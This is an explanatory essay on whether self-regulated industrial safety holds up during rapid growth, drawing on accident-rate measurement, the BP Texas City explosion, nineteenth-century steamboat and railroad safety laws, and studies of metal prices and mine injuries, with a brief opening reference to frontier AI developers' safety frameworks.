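# Whether self-regulated safety holds up when an industry grows fast

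## What is being asked and how safety is measured

Safety self-regulation means that the firms in a hazardous industry, or their association, write the safety rules, check compliance and punish breaches without a state agency. American steamboats, railroads and mines all ran this way for years before governments stepped in, and chemicals, nuclear power and aviation still rely on it in part. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, also rely partly on it. Most of them have published a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, and they do much of the compliance checking themselves.

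The question is whether self-regulated safety holds up when business is very good. A refinery with more orders than it can fill has a reason to delay repairs that stop production. Its managers and staff feel pushed to put output or deadlines before precautions, which safety researchers call production pressure. But the refinery also has more money than it had last year, so it can better afford repairs. Only accident records can show which effect is stronger, and they have to be read with some care.

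### Which growth, and whose rules

Growth can mean higher demand, higher productivity or greater capability. If the world copper price jumps, every copper mine can sell its next ton for more than its last. Economists call this a demand shock because no mine caused the jump, and mines usually respond by working more hours to produce more. Productivity is output per hour worked, which may rise while total output stays the same. Capability is what the product itself can do, and it rises when a boat gets a higher-pressure boiler or an AI model completes tasks its predecessor could not. When demand rises, a mine's past accidents are a fair guide to its future ones because it does more of the same dangerous work, but a higher-pressure boiler may fail in ways that no older boiler did.

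Productivity figures can mislead, because a firm can raise output per hour by dropping precautions that take time. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues treated a disaster near a mine as a shock that raised the cost of future accidents. In the second year after a disaster, productivity at mines in the same state fell 11%, and accident rates fell by between 18% and 80%. This suggests that some of the mines' earlier productivity came from spending less time on safety.

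"Self-regulation" is an equally loose term. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, applies it to everything from private ordering with no legal rules to delegated rules that a state enforces. In the simplest case, a firm writes rules for its own staff, and the executive responsible for the production target is often responsible for the rules too. An industry association can instead write a code for all its members, but this allows free riding, where a firm benefits from the industry's reputation for safety without paying for the precautions that earn it. *Self-regulating industry behavior* (1992), a review of a book on trade-association codes, identifies free riding as the economic obstacle to industry self-regulation and antitrust law as the legal one.

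Under delegated oversight, a state regulator lets a firm's own employees do part of the checking. Strictly, this is a mixture of state regulation and self-regulation. Its own weak point is that the person who signs the certificate is paid by the company that wants it signed.

In a study of trade associations' environmental codes, Nash observes that the codes have emerged in industries that citizens and government think lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe. Comparing industries with codes to industries without them therefore means comparing dangerous industries with safer ones, which could make the codes look useless even if they worked.

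### Why growth could cut either way

The pessimistic expectation is based on the opportunity cost of safety, which is the output a firm gives up by spending time or labour on precautions. A mine that spends an hour on safety training loses an hour of ore production. When the price of ore doubles, that hour costs twice as much in lost sales, even though the training and the danger are the same. Stopping a drill to check the roof becomes more expensive for the same reason.

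The optimistic expectation rests on financial slack, the spare cash or cheap credit that lets a firm pay for safety equipment and training. Replacing worn-out machinery takes more cash than working time, and a boom supplies cash. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) model both forces formally in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, a study of American metal mines, and conclude that theory alone cannot determine which is larger. The earlier findings they review seem to conflict. Studies of individual firms tend to find worse safety where credit is tight or profits are low, but studies of whole economies find that injury rates rise in booms, when profits are high.

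Growth may also lower risk, whatever managers intend, by bringing new machines and accumulated experience. This effect is probably strongest over decades. Over months, a boom may well dilute experience by filling the site with new hires.

Time scale also matters for the other two expectations. A manager can cancel a training day this week, while ordering and installing a ventilation system may take a year. An industry's accident rate could rise in every boom and still fall over a century, so optimists and pessimists would both find support in the same data.

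### Accident rates and exposure

A count of accidents means little without a measure of exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced an accident. Dividing the count by exposure gives an accident rate, and the choice of exposure measure can determine what that rate shows. Suppose a hypothetical coal mine has 1,000 miners who each work 2,000 hours a year. In the second year, new machines double the output per hour. In the third year, the owner also doubles the workforce.

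| | Hours worked | Tons | Deaths | Deaths per million hours | Deaths per million tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 2 million | 1 million | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Year 2, productivity doubles | 2 million | 2 million | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 3, workforce doubles | 4 million | 4 million | 8 | 2 | 2 |

In the second year the owner can truthfully announce that deaths per ton have halved, but a miner faces the same risk per hour underground as before. In the third year the number of deaths doubles, and a newspaper may well report a collapse in safety, although neither rate has changed. Deaths per ton measure how many lives are lost in producing a given supply of coal. But hours are usually the better denominator for judging whether a firm let its precautions slip, because deaths per ton depend on the power of the machines as well as the danger of the work.

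Statistics Finland defines one accident rate per million hours worked and another per employee, and the two can diverge during a boom. Charles and colleagues found that in American metal mines, a 1% rise in the price of a mine's metal leads to 0.23% more employment but 0.33% more hours in the following quarter. Each miner is working slightly longer, so accidents per miner would rise slightly even if the accident rate per hour stayed the same.

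The standard American measure counts "recordable" injuries and illnesses, roughly those that need more than first aid, per 200,000 hours, which is what 100 full-time employees work in a year. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that this rate fell from 8.5 in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, but that 5,190 people died at work in 2016, the most in eight years. The death figure is a count, and more Americans had jobs in 2016 than in the recession years around 2009, so it cannot show on its own whether an hour of work had become deadlier.

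Most company reports understate how much chance affects injury rates. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) calculated confidence intervals for the recordable rate in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. A firm with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but its true long-run rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.18 and 5.66. A firm would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year, to narrow the range around a rate of 1.0 to between 0.95 and 1.05. A rise from 1.0 to 2.0 in one company's rate during a busy year is therefore very weak evidence that its work became less safe. Pooled data from many firms can give much more precise estimates, so studies of whole industries carry more weight than any single firm's trend.

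### Practices, injuries and disasters

One can measure safety by outcomes, such as injuries and deaths, or by practices, such as inspections passed, tests run or hours of training given. Practice measures are attractive where accidents are rare because they accumulate daily and may show a decline before anyone gets hurt, but they can also be false.

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, found that supervisors knew a level transmitter was faulty but still signed off equipment checks that had not been done. The maintenance software let staff close a work order without making the repair. The refinery had investigated only three of eight known earlier releases from the drum involved in the explosion. Abnormal startups had also become routine, an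 example of what sociologists call normalization of deviance, where people come to accept a breach because no disaster has followed. Anyone who counted completed checks and closed work orders would have concluded that the plant was in decent repair. Audits that examined more than the paperwork were more accurate. One in 2003 described the condition of the infrastructure and assets as "poor", but executives did too little about it.

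Texas City is useful here as a lesson in measurement. It doesn't test rapid growth or pure self-regulation, because BP had been cutting its refineries' budgets and federal process-safety rules applied to the site. The outcome figures misled BP as badly as the maintenance records did. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the explosion and former Secretary of State James Baker led, separated personal safety (slips, falls, vehicle accidents) from process safety, which concerns leaks, corrosion, over-pressure and other failures that lead to fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and it took its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

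That mistake has an old theory behind it. In the 1930s the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich argued that many minor incidents and near misses precede each serious one. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) identify two tenets of the theory, which became known as the "safety triangle". The first is that minor incidents outnumber severe ones in a triangular ratio, and the second is that both have similar causes. If the second tenet is right, a firm that tracks minor injuries such as cut fingers is also tracking the causes of explosions.

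The evidence is mixed on whether less severe incidents predict deaths. Hallowell and colleagues found no discernible association between recordable injuries and deaths in the records of ten construction organizations. Industry members of their research alliance funded the work, and ten organizations have so few deaths that the study could easily have missed a modest link. *Heinrich Revisited (2020)*, which uses American mining data, concludes that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year, with significant caveats. In *The safety triangle*, an interview about the mining data in the trade magazine ISHN, government researchers said that the triangle held when they graded severity by days of work lost, but not when they used the mine regulator's own categories.

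So routine injuries probably provide some information about deaths at the same site. But most deaths in construction and modern mining happen one or two at a time, so we can learn little from either industry's data about accidents that kill fifteen people at once. The refinery evidence is more relevant to those accidents, and it is discouraging.

Waiting for disasters is also not much help in measuring safety, because a decade without one is compatible with a serious decline in safety. Suppose a hundred plants each run a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster every year, so that a decade brings one disaster on average. If growth doubles the risk, the chance of a decade with no disaster is still about 14%, and the chance of at most one, the average before growth, is about 41%. The panel on BP's refineries made the same point without figures, and added that quiet years can lead to complacency.

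Under-reporting also distorts injury counts. American employers reported 2.4 million nonfatal injuries and illnesses in private industry for 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which relies on what employers tell it. Barab (2026), in *Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses Decline in Last Biden Year*, puts the true number of work-related cases at two to three times the official one. Under-reporting looks less severe in Washington State, where about 70% of eligible workers' compensation claims reach the federal survey, according to Safety News Alert's *Which companies under-report injuries*. The two estimates can both be right, because the Washington comparison leaves out injuries for which nobody files a claim.

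A constant undercount would not distort trends, and Barab allows that year-to-year comparisons may still be valid. But trends become misleading if the undercount changes with business conditions. If a firm went from reporting half its injuries to reporting a third, its recorded rate would fall by a third with no change in safety. Firms have a motive to underreport because clients use the rate to choose contractors and companies use it to judge managers. Workers may also hide injuries in a slump for fear of losing their jobs, which would make booms look more dangerous by comparison. Charles and colleagues checked for changes in workers' willingness to report and concluded that these did not explain all of the rise in injuries they found. Underreporting also distorts measures of safety practice, because a firm that hears of fewer near misses opens fewer investigations and lists fewer unresolved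 safety problems.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would need an industry that regulated its own safety while growing fast. It would also need a comparison group of similar firms that did not grow or that had an outside inspector, because accident rates change for many reasons over any long period. The amount of work done (the exposure) would have to be known, so that a rise in accidents due to more work is not mistaken for worse safety.

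Peru's mining figures are encouraging, but they are a poor test of whether self-regulated safety holds up under fast growth. In *Risk-Monitoring Signals for Mining Safety Governance in Peru*, Solano Vergaray, Yupanqui-Chiarella and colleagues (2026) followed the sector from 2015 to 2024. Exports rose strongly, while incidents, minor accidents and deaths per million hours worked all fell and disabling accidents showed no clear trend. But the export figures are in current dollars, so a higher metal price looks the same as more ore, and the data cover the national sector as a single unit, with nothing to compare it to. Peru's mines also answer to state inspectors, so their safety record does not reflect self-regulation alone. The researchers claim no causal link between growth and safety, and they warn of under-reporting.

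American metal mines come closer to a usable test. Prices of different metals move at different times, so mines facing a demand shock can be compared with mines that are not, and every mine must report its employment and injuries each quarter. But the mines are not self-regulated, because federal inspectors visit them routinely. Most of the early industries that grew fast under their own rules left no reliable record of exposure, such as hours worked or miles travelled. For AI developers, nobody has settled how to measure exposure, which could be counted in models trained, hours of use or tasks completed.

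No single case has all four. Some cases test growth under outside regulation and others test self-regulation without fast growth, so an answer has to combine the two. This assumes that growth affects safety at least as strongly without an inspector as with one, which is plausible but not certain. Mendoza, in *Industry self-regulation under government intervention*, finds fewer legal violations among firms affiliated with industry bodies, and interprets the results as support for the theory that state intervention makes self-regulation more mandated and less voluntary. If that is right, some firms with no inspector would voluntarily take more care than inspected firms do, and the inspected mines would be a poor guide to how those firms behave.

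## American steamboats and railroads from 1816 to 1920

Early steamboats are a closer test of self-regulation under fast growth than today's inspected mines. On the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, known as the western rivers, owners and engineers decided for themselves how strong a boiler to buy and how hard to run it. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and five more states followed within a decade, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because they applied only to travel within a single state. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838 and its first serious one in 1852. Railroads had similar freedom until 1893.

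### Steamboats before effective inspection

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reconstructs the missing record of how far passengers travelled by steamboat on the western rivers, a measure of their exposure to accidents. It estimates that they travelled about 31 million miles in 1825 and 1.9 billion in 1860.

Steamboat engines became more powerful. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, puts the boiler pressure of eastern boats at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch. Western boats began at 50 to 125 pounds and passed 200 by the mid-1850s. They needed the power because a strong current could push a weak boat onto the rocks or into another boat. Engineers habitually disabled safety valves to get more power, and this was sometimes reasonable because too little power also put people at risk of drowning.

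The large majority of boiler explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main engine, so it stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. As the water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed iron and weakened it. Letting the steam down would have been safer, but raising it again at every landing took valuable time. The remedy was the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing while the boat stood still. Owners adopted it widely in the years just before the Act of 1852 required an adequate water supply.

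Growth also lowered the average skill of steamboat engineers. Bernhardt describes a labour market flooded with inexperienced engineers by the 1830s, some with apprenticeships of only three months. Owners hired them because they were cheap, and skilled men either left the boats or lowered their standards. The engineers' associations tried to police the trade by investigating accidents involving their own members, but untrained men kept entering it.

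The exact number of people killed in steamboat boiler explosions is unknown. The most widely quoted totals for the three decades to 1848 are 233 explosions and 2,563 deaths, which Bernhardt credits to Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain who sent them to the Commissioner of Patents in 1850. Later historians have arrived at totals from 2,221 to 3,270 deaths. The Commissioner had sent the Senate an official report on boiler explosions in December 1848, and US Deadly Events' *1830 — Apr 18, steamer Caledonia boiler explosion* reprints its entry on the Caledonia, which burst her boilers below New Madrid, Missouri, and killed nine people. The stated cause was an original defect in a boiler, and she was recorded as not racing.

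Langlois and colleagues give yearly figures for the western rivers, which can be compared across three periods. A person-mile here is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per billion person-miles | Explosions a year per 100,000 tons of boats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1825–1838, no federal law | 6.8 | 71 | 277 | 19 |
| 1839–1852, weak law | 10.8 | 111 | 92 | 10 |
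| 1853–1860, strong law | 5.9 | 72 | 28 | 3 |

(The printed traffic figure for 1830 repeats the one for 1828. The table assumes about 149 million person-miles for 1830, which fits the growth of the fleet and yields whole numbers of explosions and deaths.)

In the middle period, yearly deaths rose by more than half while the risk per mile fell by two-thirds. Boats became more crowded over time, which alone would have lowered the number of explosions per person-mile. The last column therefore compares explosions with the size of the fleet, and by that measure they also fell.

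The six years before the first federal law, 1833 to 1838, are the most useful for the question of growth. Traffic more than doubled, while explosions stayed between 20 and 26 per billion person-miles every year. While owners policed themselves, deaths rose roughly in proportion to traffic, and safety precautions did not visibly improve or slip.

These figures cover only boilers. A *Louisville Courier* tally, reprinted in Villanova University Library's *Statistics on Steamboat Disasters in 1860* (2017), lists 125 steamboat accidents on the western waters in the first half of 1860. Six were explosions, and 47 involved snags, the submerged trees that tore open hulls. The economists' series has six explosions for all of 1860, the same number the *Courier* counted in half the year, so it may miss a few.

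### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

The Act of 1838 followed the explosion of the Moselle near Cincinnati, which killed 151 people. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine boilers twice a year, but the law set no criteria for the examinations. The inspectors' only income from the job was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues consider even the honest ones close to useless, because looking at a boiler does not show whether it can hold its pressure.

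The Act also tried to deter accidents through liability. It made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and it exposed crew to manslaughter charges. Few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

Congress tried again in 1852. According to Stein's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (1992), the new Steamboat Inspection Service had nine supervising inspectors, and the government now paid for inspections. Each year inspectors had to fill the boilers with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level, a test that finds a weak boiler without scalding anyone. They could order repairs at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. The law also required stamped iron plate and a locked safety valve the crew could not tamper with. The Act applied only to boats that carried passengers.

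Western steamboat owners pushed for the licensing of engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. An owner who hired a cheap engineer saved on wages, but if every owner did so, the whole trade became more dangerous, and no owner could prevent that by paying more for a good engineer. If that is right, self-regulation was failing to provide safety that the owners wanted.

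The Act also capped boiler pressure, at 110 pounds per square inch according to Langlois and colleagues and at 150 according to Bernhardt. Crews ignored the cap and usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds, and inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170. So the pressure limit probably wasn't what made boats safer after 1852.

Historians disagree about how much credit the laws deserve. John G. Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) is the standard account. As Langlois and colleagues summarise it, the unregulated system failed, and public outcry and scientists' work then pushed a reluctant country into enlightened regulation. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard law paper, also credits the two Acts with a sharp fall in explosions and deaths.

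Langlois and colleagues reply that boats had been getting steadily safer per mile from the beginning. They regressed explosions per person-mile on time, the age of the fleet, crowding and a variable for each Act. The variable for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant. The one for the 1852 Act was significant and corresponds to about 65% fewer explosions than the other factors would predict. They also tested false starting dates and found no effect for those before 1852, which counts against the idea that a decline already under way explains the result.

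They also project the pre-1852 trend in the explosion rate forward. Multiplying the projected rate by each year's traffic gives about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the actual 47. The gap narrows from about 17 explosions in 1853 to about 4 in 1860 because the projection makes the untestable assumption that boats would have kept getting safer without the law.

The earlier decline was uneven, however. The explosion rate was flat from 1833 to 1838, fell by more than half in 1839, and then fluctuated around the lower level for years. In a regression that includes a time trend, the trend can easily absorb a sudden drop, so the failure to find an effect of the 1838 Act is weak evidence that it had none. The $5 inspections seem unlikely to have halved the explosion rate, but the threat of a manslaughter charge might have made some crews more careful. The standard western engine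 had also reached its mature design by the end of the 1830s, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

The same economists suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute of Philadelphia to study explosions, and its team blew up test boilers in a quarry. The study disproved several popular theories, including the belief that water in a boiler could split into explosive hydrogen and oxygen. But only 500 copies were printed separately, and few rivermen knew of the study until the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in his report, 10,000 copies of which went out in 1849. The explosion rate was about 25% lower in 1849–1852 than in the ten years before. After the 1852 Act it fell by a further 70%. Knowledge can take longer than three years to spread, so the research may explain some of the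 later fall, as may the doctor pump. Even so, the 1852 Act, with its paid inspectors and real test, is the best-supported explanation.

### Boiler insurance and the engineers' code

Private remedies came later and mostly concerned boilers on land. According to the trade magazine Design World, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened a year after the steamboat Sultana exploded in 1865. It both insured and inspected boilers. An insurer that has to pay for explosions has a reason to look for cracks before a boiler fails, and owners who want cover have a reason to let its inspectors in. This private oversight isn't self-regulation in the strict sense, because the inspector works for the insurer, which loses money if he is too lenient.

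The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, founded in 1880, published a code for testing boilers in 1884. An explosion at Brockton, Massachusetts, killed people in 1905, and the state issued boiler rules in 1908. The society published a fuller boiler code in 1914. Design World reports that industry resisted along the way. The society had no power to punish anyone, so its code was binding only where a government adopted it.

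It is hard to say how much these measures improved safety. The Hartford company counted about one boiler explosion a day nationwide in 1897, three decades after it opened, but far more boilers were in use by then. Owners who bought insurance may also have been more careful to begin with, so even a very low explosion rate among insured boilers would not prove that inspection prevented explosions.

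### Couplers, brakes and the railroad boom

American railroads were dangerous partly because their builders were short of money. Some of the earliest lines used thin iron straps on wooden rails, and Engineering Ethics Blog's *Death Rode the Rails, Indeed* (2020) describes how the straps could come loose and thrust up through the carriage floor. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, by the economic historian Mark Aldrich, attributes the danger more generally to thin traffic and high wages, which led companies to economize on both capital and labour. They built poor track with few signals, which caused many derailments and collisions. States had set up railroad commissions as early as the 1840s, but these had few powers. In 1889 American railroad workers died on the job at more than twice the British rate.

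Freight crews had the most dangerous railroad work because they stepped between moving cars to couple them and rode on the cars to work the brakes. Around 1887, George Westinghouse adapted his air brake to long freight trains and Ely Janney developed an automatic coupler. Both inventions raised productivity as well as safety, and railroads began to install them after 1888. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 made them compulsory.

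Aldrich gives death rates in each of three years for trainmen, the workers who coupled cars and worked the brakes. Subtracting the deaths from coupling and braking leaves the deaths from all other causes.

| Deaths per 1,000 American trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| All other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
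| Total | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

Coupling and braking deaths fell by 27% between 1889 and 1895, and by another 23% by 1901. Voluntary adoption and the law both contributed. Railroads had started installing the safety equipment before Congress acted because it partly paid for itself. But an automatic coupler is of little use if the next car has an old one, and cars travelled all over the country on other companies' trains. Companies that kept old couplers therefore made everyone else's investment less valuable, and a legal requirement could make them switch. With figures for only 1889, 1895 and 1901, and the Act passed midway between the first two, we can't tell how much of the decline was due to each.

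Between 1895 and 1901, the American death rate from causes other than coupling and braking rose by about 60%. Traffic was weak in 1895, after the financial panic of 1893, and a boom began in about 1897. Longer hours may explain some of the rise, since these are deaths per worker, but hours can't have risen by anything like 60%. British trainmen's total death rate fell by almost a third over the same years. It is likely that American lines became more dangerous as they got busier, and that the lives saved by the new equipment hid much of this change in the overall rate. However, this comparison covers only two years, and 1895 was a slump year.

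The boom ended in 1907. Aldrich (2010), in *Death Rode the Rails*, counts nearly twelve thousand passengers, workers and others killed that year, which made railroads the largest cause of violent death in the country. Traffic had also grown a great deal, so this count does not measure the risk per worker or per mile. Passengers were a small share of the deaths. In 1900, about ten employees had died for every passenger.

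The 1893 Act targeted two of the biggest risks. After 1900, Congress passed many more rules for locomotives and freight cars. Aldrich judges that most of them probably helped a little, but that their combined effect was small because they dealt with minor risks.

### Liability and the Safety First campaigns

For most of this period, a worker's death could cost an American railroad very little. Courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault, or had been hurt by a fellow employee. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of fatal work injuries led to any payment, and that the average payment was about half a year's wages.

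A 1908 federal law removed much of this protection for railroads in interstate commerce. According to Aldrich, a worker's death that had once cost the company perhaps $200 now cost about $2,000. State workers' compensation laws, which paid injured workers without a lawsuit, had a similar effect in other industries from 1910.

In the "Safety First" campaigns that followed, railroads and other large firms set up safety departments and committees of managers and workers, and in 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to pool what they learned. No law required them to do this, so it counts as self-regulation. Railroad workers' death rates fell steadily after 1910.

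Aldrich attributes most of the improvement to the higher cost of accidents. The timing supports him, since large firms became interested in safety quite suddenly. Small firms paid essentially the same compensation premiums whatever their accident record, so they saved little by becoming safer, and they reduced their risks less than large firms did. This comparison is suggestive at best, because small firms also had fewer engineers and less money to spend on safety. Safety also improved because fewer workers quit, which meant fewer inexperienced recruits, and because technology continued to improve.

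The campaigns and the new liability might each have achieved less without the other, since firms also needed safety departments that knew what to fix. Even with both, Aldrich finds that safety continued to deteriorate in booms, when companies worked railroads, mines and factories to the limit and labour turnover rose. In American manufacturing, injuries per million hours rose from 14.9 in 1939 to 18.6 in 1945, more than three decades after the firms' safety campaigns began.

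## Mines under price booms and productivity growth

Aldrich's evidence that safety worsened in booms comes from comparing busy years with slack ones, which differ in more than demand. Factories in 1945, for example, made different products and employed different workers than in 1939. Metal mines allow a closer comparison because the price of copper can rise in a year when the price of gold does not. Charles and colleagues matched world prices for 16 metals from 1983 to 2015 with quarterly records from the American mines that produced them.

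All these mines were subject to federal safety rules written and enforced by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). MSHA must inspect each underground mine four times a year and each surface mine twice, and it fines mines for violations. The study therefore isolates the effect of growth and does not test self-regulation.

### How a higher price affects accidents

Charles and colleagues start from a firm that chooses how much to produce and how much safety equipment to rent. It maximises

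p·q − κ·A(q, T(q), E) − R·E

The firm sells output q at price p. A is the number of accidents, and each one costs the firm κ through higher insurance premiums, extra wages for dangerous work, and bad publicity. T is safety training, which takes hours away from production, so T falls as q rises. E is safety equipment, which the firm rents at R per unit. A higher price for its metal makes the firm a better credit risk, so R falls as p rises.

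If the price goes up, the firm produces more, because the next ton now earns more than the expected cost of the accidents it causes. More output means more accidents, and each additional ton is more dangerous than the last because an expanding mine has to dig deeper or in less stable ground. The extra output also takes time from training, which causes more accidents. But equipment is now cheaper for the firm, so it rents more, which prevents some accidents. Total accidents could therefore rise or fall.

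If a mining firm receives cash from elsewhere while the price of its own metal stays the same, an hour of production is worth no more than before, so the firm has no new reason to cut training. It buys better equipment, and accidents fall. This prediction assumes that equipment, training and output affect accidents independently. If better equipment makes fast production less dangerous, the firm may respond by speeding up, and the extra cash could then raise accidents.

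The model can also be used to make a rough guess about mines without inspectors, though Charles and colleagues do not use it that way. Fines add to κ, so removing the inspector lowers κ. In the simplest version, where accidents follow quadratic curves in output and equipment, halving κ quadruples both the number of accidents and the number that a price rise adds, so the percentage increase stays the same. On these assumptions, a boom would hurt more people at a self-regulated mine, mainly because the mine was more dangerous to begin with. Real mines need not follow quadratic curves, but the model does not imply that a boom must raise accidents by a larger percentage where nobody inspects.

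### Why metal prices make a good test

A well-managed mine may win more customers and also have fewer injuries, so a simple comparison of busy and quiet mines would not separate the effect of demand on safety from the effect of management.

World metal prices avoid most of this problem because no American mine can move them. In 2014 the United States produced less than 10% of the world's output of every metal in the study except molybdenum, where its share was about 23%. Prices also move for reasons unconnected with American mine safety. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia needed hard currency and sold large quantities of aluminium abroad, which lowered the aluminium price with little if any effect on other metals. Political trouble in Kazakhstan, a large uranium producer, can change the uranium price without affecting the gold price.

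Charles and colleagues compared each mine with itself a year earlier, which removes seasonal effects and lasting differences in geology and management. They then related the change in injuries to the change in the metal's price one quarter before, after removing effects common to all mines in a given year, such as a new federal rule. In effect, they tested whether copper mines became more dangerous relative to gold mines when the price of copper rose relative to that of gold. They also found that future prices had no effect on present injuries, as should be the case, which makes it less likely that prices and injuries just happened to follow similar trends.

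### What followed a 1% price rise

| | Change in the quarter after a 1% price rise |
| --- | --- |
| Hours worked | +0.33% |
| Injuries and illnesses | +0.14% |
| Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker | +0.15% |
| Severe injuries (death, permanent disability or days off work) | +0.05% |
| Violations found in routine inspections | +0.13% |
| Violations with high negligence | +0.05% |

Inspectors record high negligence when the operator was in a position to know about a dangerous condition and had no mitigating excuse. The rise in such violations suggests that managers, as well as miners, were responsible. (The paper's text gives this effect as 6% in one place, but its table and introduction give 0.05%.) Pay practices also suggest that managers played a part, because miners had little financial reason of their own to hurry when metal prices rose. Piece rates were rare, and Charles and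 colleagues found no sign that bonuses varied with those prices.

New hires explain part of the increase. Injuries rose 0.15% among workers with less than six months at the mine, compared with 0.05% among those with longer service. Injuries from over-exertion, falls, moving objects and contact with machinery all increased. Charles and colleagues argue that tired or crowded workers cannot account for all of these, and that falls and machinery injuries probably also reflect poor maintenance or missing precautions.

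The increase was larger underground, at 0.19% compared with 0.11% in surface mines, although the difference is only marginally significant. Planners fix the limits of a surface pit before digging starts. Underground miners can tunnel into new areas that are worth mining only when prices are high, and some of these areas have unstable ground.

Charles and colleagues found that mineral prices from one or two years earlier had no visible effect on injuries once they accounted for the current price. If mines had spent much of the money from an earlier boom on durable safety equipment, their later injuries should have been lower.

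The estimates describe small price changes and may not hold for large ones, but extrapolating to a doubled price gives a better sense of scale. If the price doubled for a mine with 100 full-time workers and the sample's average injury rate, about 7.7 injuries a year per 100 workers, hours would rise by about 26% and the injury rate by about 11%. The mine would then have the equivalent of 126 full-time workers and nearly 11 injuries a year. Of the roughly three extra injuries, two would come from the extra hours and one from greater danger per hour.

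The same study's direct estimate of the effect on the number of injuries gives a different answer. Injuries rise by 0.14% for each 1% rise in price, so a doubling of the price would raise the mine's injuries by only 10%, to about 8.5 a year. If hours rise by a quarter, that would mean fewer injuries per hour worked.

The likely cause is the treatment of zeros. A small mine has no injuries in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Charles and colleagues added a small constant before taking logs. The estimated percentage then depends partly on how large the constant is relative to the typical value, which differs between the count and the rate. Longer hours can also raise the measured rate even when risk is unchanged, because a small mine that works longer more often has a quarter with one injury instead of none. That injury raises the logged rate a lot, while the extra hours lower it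 only a little. The 0.15% may therefore include some injuries that came simply from more work. Charles and colleagues got similar results with methods that treat zeros differently, but they report these checks only for the number of injuries, not for the rate.

The violation figures have a similar weakness. Inspectors have more to find at a mine where more people are working, and violations rose less than hours worked did.

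The study is strong evidence that more miners get hurt and inspectors find more violations when prices rise, but weaker evidence that each hour of work becomes more dangerous. Each hour probably does become more dangerous, since injuries per hour also rose in American manufacturing during the wartime boom, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The results also depend heavily on gold mines, which make up about 70% of the mines for which Charles and colleagues had prices.

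### Money from a sister mine

Many mining companies own mines for different metals. If the silver price rises, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine has more cash, and it may spend some of it at the gold mine. The gold is worth no more than before, so the gold mine's injury record should reflect the effect of extra cash without a higher opportunity cost.

Charles and colleagues found that a 1% rise in the average price of the sister mines' metals lowered a mine's injuries by 0.021%. In the same group of mines, a 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal raised its injuries by 0.12%. Injuries fell by about as much when they counted only sister mines in other counties, where the company could less easily swap workers between sites. When they replaced the sister mines' metal prices with the price of a random metal the company did not produce, the effect disappeared.

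The benefit appeared within a few months, which is plausible because some safety equipment is quick to install. For example, mines can replace steel hoisting cables with synthetic ones, which cost more but recoil less if they break.

The 0.12% figure is about six times the other, but this ratio isn't a fair comparison of the opportunity cost of safety with financial slack. A parent company may spread its silver profits over many mines or pay them out to shareholders, so little of the money may reach the gold mine. The 0.12% is also a net figure, because a mine whose own metal becomes more valuable has more cash for safety.

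Comparing single mines with mines in larger groups suggests that financial slack matters more than this. When a mine's own price rose by 1%, injuries rose by about 0.07% at single mines and 0.16% at group mines. Group mines can already draw on the group's cash, so a higher price relieves them less. If finance explains the whole gap, the extra cash at single mines offsets roughly half of the injuries that a higher price would otherwise add. But the gap is only marginally significant, and single mines may differ from group mines in other ways. The sister-mine results come from 336 mines owned by 79 firms.

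Both effects are probably real, and opportunity cost was the larger at these mines. Charles and colleagues suggest that regulators might vary the severity of enforcement with demand, since inspection schedules and fines don't currently depend on it.

### Copper deaths in Chile

In October 2010, rescuers in Chile brought up 33 men who had spent 69 days trapped 700 metres underground in a copper mine. All of them survived, but 43 copper miners died in other accidents that year, the most in over two decades. The average copper price also reached a record high that year. In *Commodity price and fatalities in mining*, Arratia-Solar and Paredes (2023) analysed 21 years of Chilean accident data and found a strong positive correlation between price and deaths once copper passed about $5,200 a tonne.

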